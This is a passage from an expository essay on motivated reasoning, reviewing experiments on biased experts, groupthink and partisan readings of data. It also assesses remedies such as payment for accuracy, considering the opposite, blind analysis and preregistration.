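Courts often rely on experts whom one side has hired. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on sexual offenders. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender's risk of reoffending with two standard tools.

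Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 80 per cent of the prosecution's experts would have scored that offender above the defence's average. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the difference was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. This fits the evidence that people are more biased when the facts leave more room for interpretation.

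The experiment does not show that the experts believed their scores. Unlike the litigants and debaters, they had no reward for accuracy, and some may have slanted their scores to please a client who could hire them again. Whether they believed the scores matters little to a court, which receives a slanted score either way. But an expert who sincerely believed a biased score could not tell the court how to correct it.

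### Telling people what they want to hear

A listener's bias can also give an otherwise honest speaker a reason to lie. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the engineer misleads the town because she wants a different barrier, but the speaker in Thaler's *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) has no stake in the facts and only wants people to believe her.

Suppose a speaker knows whether crime has risen or fallen and sends a listener a message saying which. The listener then rates how likely the message is to be true. The speaker gets 1 cent for each percentage point of his rating, and telling the truth is worth 10 cents to her because she dislikes lying. If the listener is unbiased and expects honesty, he will rate either message 100 per cent, so she has no reason to lie.

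Now suppose he wants crime to have fallen, and rates a message that it has risen at only 80 per cent. If crime has risen, lying will earn her 20 cents more, which outweighs the 10 cents that honesty is worth to her. She will say that crime has fallen whatever the truth is, so he will learn nothing from her message. She would do this even if she were wrong about his bias, because her decision depends on how she expects him to react.

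Thaler tested this with American social media users and political questions like those in his earlier experiments. Receivers first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. Senders saw the correct answer and chose a true or false message for each probability a receiver might have given. Some senders earned more if receivers rated their messages as truthful, and the others earned nothing extra.

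Senders who were paid to seem truthful sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than unpaid senders, an increase of about a third. They were also about 7 points more likely to lie when the false answer suited the receiver's party than when the true one did, a pattern unpaid senders did not show. Senders made a separate choice for each belief the receiver might already hold, so they were responding to the receiver's party and not just repeating what he already thought.

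The receivers knew whether senders were paid for good ratings but trusted paid senders as much as unpaid ones. In a second experiment, most senders were willing to pay to learn a receiver's party when the question was political, and used the information to send more false messages. On average, senders overestimated how much party affected receivers' trust.

This makes it harder for people with different politics to agree. People with no political aims of their own may send each side false messages that suit it. Even someone who judged the messages without bias could go wrong if she trusted senders who had expected her to be biased.

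### When denial spreads through a group

People who work together may agree because they share a bias. Roland Bénabou's 2013 paper *Groupthink* models how this can happen even when everyone has seen the same bad news and nobody is trying to mislead anyone. In his model, people dislike expecting a bad future, and each person's beliefs affect how well the others do.

In a simplified example, a woman and ten colleagues are working on a failing project, and all of them have seen the figures. She will lose 2 units when it fails, plus 1 more for every colleague who denies the problem and keeps spending. If she accepts the figures, she will dread the loss, and the dread will be half as bad as the loss itself. If she denies them, she will avoid the dread but make mistakes that lose her 3 units.

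If all her colleagues face the facts, she expects to lose 2 units, and her dread of that loss amounts to 1 unit. That dread is easier to bear than the harm from denial, so she faces the facts too. If all ten are in denial, she expects to lose 12 units and her dread rises to 6, so she is better off denying the problem. Denial becomes the better choice for her when more than four colleagues are in denial. The same group, with the same figures, could therefore settle into either shared realism or shared denial.

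Denial spreads in this example because each person's denial makes the truth worse for everyone else. Bénabou's model predicts that people will be less inclined to deny the truth when others' denial makes it better for them. If optimistic colleagues worked harder and so reduced her losses, she would find the figures easier to accept. The model also implies that denial in a company will tend to spread from managers to their staff, since managers' mistakes usually harm staff more than staff's mistakes harm managers.

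Bénabou supports the model with examples of corporate and financial disasters in which people ignored warnings. These cases fit the model, but employees may instead have kept quiet to protect their jobs, or reasonably assumed that their managers knew something they did not. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure private beliefs and vary how much one person's mistakes harm the others.

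If the model is right, having different goals can sometimes help people see the facts. An outside auditor who would lose nothing if the project failed has no reason to dread bad figures, so she can accept them even if everyone working on the project is in denial.

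## What reduces motivated reasoning?

People with a stake in the facts, unlike Bénabou's outside auditor, need help to judge them fairly, and telling them to be fair is rarely enough. Warning the mock litigants about bias did not reduce it, and similar instructions did little to reduce bias in language models.

More promising remedies target a particular step. Skill and reflection could help people evaluate evidence better, while payment could make them try harder or report more honestly. Considering the opposite brings neglected possibilities to mind. Blinding and similar procedures control what a person knows when she makes a judgement.

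### Numerical skill

If people misread unwelcome evidence because they lack the skill to interpret it, those who are better with numbers should be less biased. Kunda's account allows that they could be more biased, because a skilled person can build a better case for what she wants to believe.

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues compared these ideas in an experiment with 1,111 American adults. They measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, with a nine-question test. Some participants then saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream.

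| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The trial suggests that the cream does harm, because 75 per cent of the people who used it got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not use it. The cream seems to work if one compares only whole numbers, because the 223 people who got better with it outnumber both the 75 who used it and did not get better and the 107 who got better without it. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* describes this as a common error.

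Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, or were told that the numbers showed the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with columns for cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. The quick answer was wrong in every version.

Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun ban question, they did much better only when the right answer fit their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people who scored seven on the numeracy test were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it supported their politics than when it did not. For people who scored three, the gap was 25 points.

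Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people check the ratios only when the quick answer is unwelcome. If a supporter of the ban first thinks that it increased crime, she looks again and finds her mistake. If she first thinks that it reduced crime, she stops there.

#### The replications

Kahan and Peters found the effect again in a new sample, and an Australian team found it with figures about climate change. Most other attempts have been less successful. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Some researchers call the result a failure to replicate, but *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts it as mixed.

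In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people were biased, but that numerate people were no more biased than others. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, a study of 746 Western Europeans on the subject of immigration. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables about subjects such as masks and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them.

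Kahan and Peters argued that some replications failed because their samples did not represent Americans well. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers agreed it was suitable. They used the original numbers and five political topics, including gun control and taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Controlling for their prior beliefs about the topic reduced this gap only to 8.1 points, so prior beliefs do not explain most of it. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control alone, the bias was about 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. Kahan had found greater bias among more numerate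 people, but the difference between the groups here was not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence so far that numerical skill does not make political bias worse, but it doesn't show that skill reduces the bias either. Numerate people made fewer mistakes overall, but their mistakes still favored their own side. None of these studies taught people to be more numerate, so they cannot show what training would do.

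Making the evidence easier to read may work better. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) report in *Motivated Numeracy* that people's political bias fell significantly when they saw a simplified version of a numerical problem. A newspaper that printed 75 and 84 per cent, for example, would spare readers the step where most of Kahan's participants went wrong.

### Reflection and self-control

Some people are more inclined than others to question their first answer. Psychologists measure this habit, called cognitive reflection, with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Inhibitory control is the related ability to hold back an automatic response. Researchers can measure it by asking people to press a button for most signals but not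 a particular one.

*Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026) measured reflection and inhibitory control in 504 people in the UK, who rated 4,963 news messages between them. Participants showed motivated reasoning on several political and non-political topics, and neither ability seemed to make much difference. On political topics, more reflective people were probably slightly less biased, which counts against the idea that reflection mainly helps people defend their side. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

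An earlier description of the data, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), put the odds at 20 to 1 that more reflective people were less biased on political topics. That is about 95 per cent confidence in the direction of the link, but it doesn't show whether the link is large enough to matter. Because the study measured how reflective people already were, it also doesn't show that encouraging people to reflect would make them less biased.

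Reflective people can be better informed even when they are politically divided. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021) found some evidence that more sophisticated thinkers in the United States were further apart politically in December 2020. But in both parties, the more sophisticated thinkers held fewer false beliefs about the disease. Measuring only the distance between the parties would have missed this.

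### Paying people to be right

When American pollsters ask about the economy, supporters of the president's party tend to give more positive answers than its opponents. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested whether people believe these answers. In 2004, the researchers asked 618 people factual questions about subjects such as the unemployment rate, and offered some of them $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, they surveyed another 1,511 people, offering a third of them $2 per correct answer and showing another third a message asking them to be as accurate as possible. A time limit made it hard to look the answers up.

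The payments and the message both significantly reduced the gap between the parties. Neither gave people new information, so some participants must have known a better answer than the one they first gave, or been able to work one out when they tried.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that paying people for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Also paying them for admitting that they did not know brought the reduction to about 80 per cent.

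An example shows why the second payment helps. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a woman gets 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from choosing the one that flatters her party. She thinks this answer has a 20 per cent chance of being correct and another has a 60 per cent chance. If nobody pays her, she gives the flattering answer. If a correct answer earns $1, the flattering answer is worth 30 cents to her and the other is worth 60, so she switches even though her belief has not changed.

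Now suppose a man has no idea which answer is right and gives each a 25 per cent chance. Even with the $1 reward, he will choose the flattering one, because it is worth 35 cents to him and the others are worth 25. He will admit his ignorance only if "don't know" pays more than 35 cents.

Paying respondents can therefore show that two parties disagree less than a survey suggests, without changing anyone's mind. It may also change some beliefs, if it makes people search their memories more thoroughly or stop assuming that the economy must be bad because the other party is in power. Zimmermann's larger reward seems to have affected memory in this way. The survey experiments cannot show how much of the change came from honesty and how much from extra thought.

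Paying people for accuracy has been less effective when the bias affects how they interpret evidence. Payment did not reduce wishful thinking about briefly shown patterns, and participants in Thaler's study favoured their own party's news even though honest answers paid the most.

Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, showed 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates, similar to the one Kahan used. They told about two-thirds of them beforehand that a correct answer would earn $1. About 42 per cent of people answered correctly with or without the reward, which may have made them try harder but didn't teach them to compare ratios. With the reward, the estimated political bias fell from 15 points to 9 among more numerate people and from 4 points to about zero among less numerate people, but the overall reduction was not statistically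 significant.

### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston used the death penalty experiment to test two kinds of advice. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

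Asking students to be unbiased when they evaluated studies made little difference. Students who considered the opposite result no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their views did not polarise. In a second experiment, participants chose questions to find out whether someone had a particular personality. They chose more balanced questions when the materials drew their attention to the opposite personality. People can want to be fair without knowing what to do differently, and considering the opposite gives them a specific step to take.

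Advice to judge both sides by the same standard can also mislead people. The listener who gave deterrence a probability of 0.8 had good reason to be more suspicious of a commentator who denied it than of one who affirmed it, so she would have been wrong to judge them alike. The advice is safer when she is judging something that does not depend on a study's result, such as whether it had a proper control group.

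Lord and colleagues measured whether people treated both sides alike, not whether they were accurate. A 1980 study by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff measured accuracy, using two-choice general-knowledge questions. People who wrote down a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong were less overconfident, but writing down a reason in its favour did not help. The participants had little reason to want either answer to be true, so the study shows that the method can correct overconfidence, but not that it can overcome a strong wish.

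#### Weaknesses in one's own case

Litigants strongly want to win. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked some participants in the motorcycle case to list their own side's weaknesses before negotiating. They explained that people in disputes often overlook such weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge's decision.

| | Pairs | Average gap between predicted awards | Failed to settle |
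|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 26 | $21,800 | 35% |
| Listed weaknesses | 23 | $4,700 | 4% |

Nine pairs without the list failed to settle, compared with only one pair that had it. A warning alone had not helped, so the listing itself probably did. Participants do not seem to have overcorrected, because those playing the motorcyclist still predicted slightly higher awards on average than those playing the driver.

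The researchers had also tried asking people to write an essay making their opponent's case, but this did not significantly increase settlements. Perhaps people can write such an essay without applying it to their own chances, whereas a list of weaknesses is directly about those chances. Nobody has tested that explanation, and 49 pairs is a small sample. Hippel and Hoeppner found a smaller bias than the original litigant experiments did, so correcting it may also help less.

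### Hiding the answer

People cannot favour the choice that supports their preferred conclusion if they do not know which choice that is. In blind data analysis, researchers therefore make decisions about the data before they can see how those decisions affect the result. For example, they may see two groups of patients labelled only "A" and "B", decide which doubtful measurements to exclude, and only then find out which group was treated.

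In the 1930s, the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he asked his machinist to set at roughly 340 degrees. He did not measure the angle exactly until he had finished the rest of his analysis, so while he worked he could not tell whether a correction moved his result towards the value he expected. Particle physicists now often get the same protection by having a computer add a secret number to their data.

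The case for blind analysis in physics rests mostly on reasoning, but medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent on average.

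A larger study in 2020 compared blinded trials with unblinded ones on the same medical questions and found no average difference in their results. Those trials could have differed in many other ways, so the 2012 comparison is more direct. Neither study shows whether hope or expectation influenced assessors, but blinding protects against both.

#### The order of evidence in forensic work

Forensic examiners must see both fingerprints to compare them, but a method called sequential unmasking improves the order in which they see them. An examiner first records the features of the print from the crime scene, then looks at the suspect's print and must document any change to the original reading. This would not have stopped the FBI's examiner from seeing a resemblance to Brandon Mayfield's print, but it would have shown how many features he reinterpreted afterwards.

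In 2015, Bradford Ulery and colleagues reported on 170 examiners who marked features on fingerprints before and after seeing a possible match. When the examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features about 90 per cent of the time. Most of those matches were correct, so a change is not necessarily a sign of bias. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. That is a good reason to record which features were marked before the comparison, but the study did not test whether keeping such a record prevents mistakes.

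More direct evidence supports having a second fingerprint examiner work without knowing the first one's conclusion. In a 2011 study by Ulery's team, 169 examiners made six false matches in about 4,000 comparisons of prints from different people. No two examiners made the same error, so an independent check would have caught all six.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing a plan for a study before seeing the results. It limits a researcher's freedom to choose an analysis because of the result it gives. Suppose there is no real effect, and she can choose among five independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant result by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. She may then sincerely decide that the analysis with the significant result was the most sensible one. If she had to name one analysis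 in advance, the chance would stay at 5 per cent.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of those published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish whatever the outcome. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

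Both differences are large, but neither comparison was randomised. Treatments for heart disease had improved by 2000, which made further gains harder. Psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, and journals' willingness to publish null results could also explain much of the difference in psychology.

A preregistered plan can also be wrong. Chung and colleagues discovered after collecting their data that some of their registered equations left out necessary terms. They published the original and corrected analyses together, so readers could see that the correction hardly mattered. Preregistration makes such decisions visible, but it doesn't stop a researcher from choosing a question that favours her theory or from explaining away the answer.

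### Designing the test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state their predictions beforehand. Each side has a motive to look for flaws the other would rather miss. Agreeing on the method in advance also makes it harder for the side whose prediction fails to find fault with the method later. Stagnaro and colleagues borrowed part of this idea when they asked a member of Kahan's team to approve their sample.

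An early collaboration between opposing researchers settled a dispute about whether people work harder towards goals they helped set. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found that it makes little difference. In 1988 they published joint experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced most of the disagreement to differences in their instructions. Latham had given people reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had simply told them what to do. Both had reported real results without noticing how much the instructions mattered.

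Other collaborations have changed fewer minds. In 2025, a large team published a test of two leading theories of consciousness with 256 participants. Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions, and researchers who supported neither theory ran the experiments. Some important predictions of each theory failed, but neither theory's leading supporters abandoned it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether disputes assigned to adversarial collaboration reach the truth sooner than those assigned to ordinary research, so the case for the method still rests on reasoning and individual examples. Even when the collaborators keep their opinions, other scientists, who have less reason to defend either side, can see which predictions failed.
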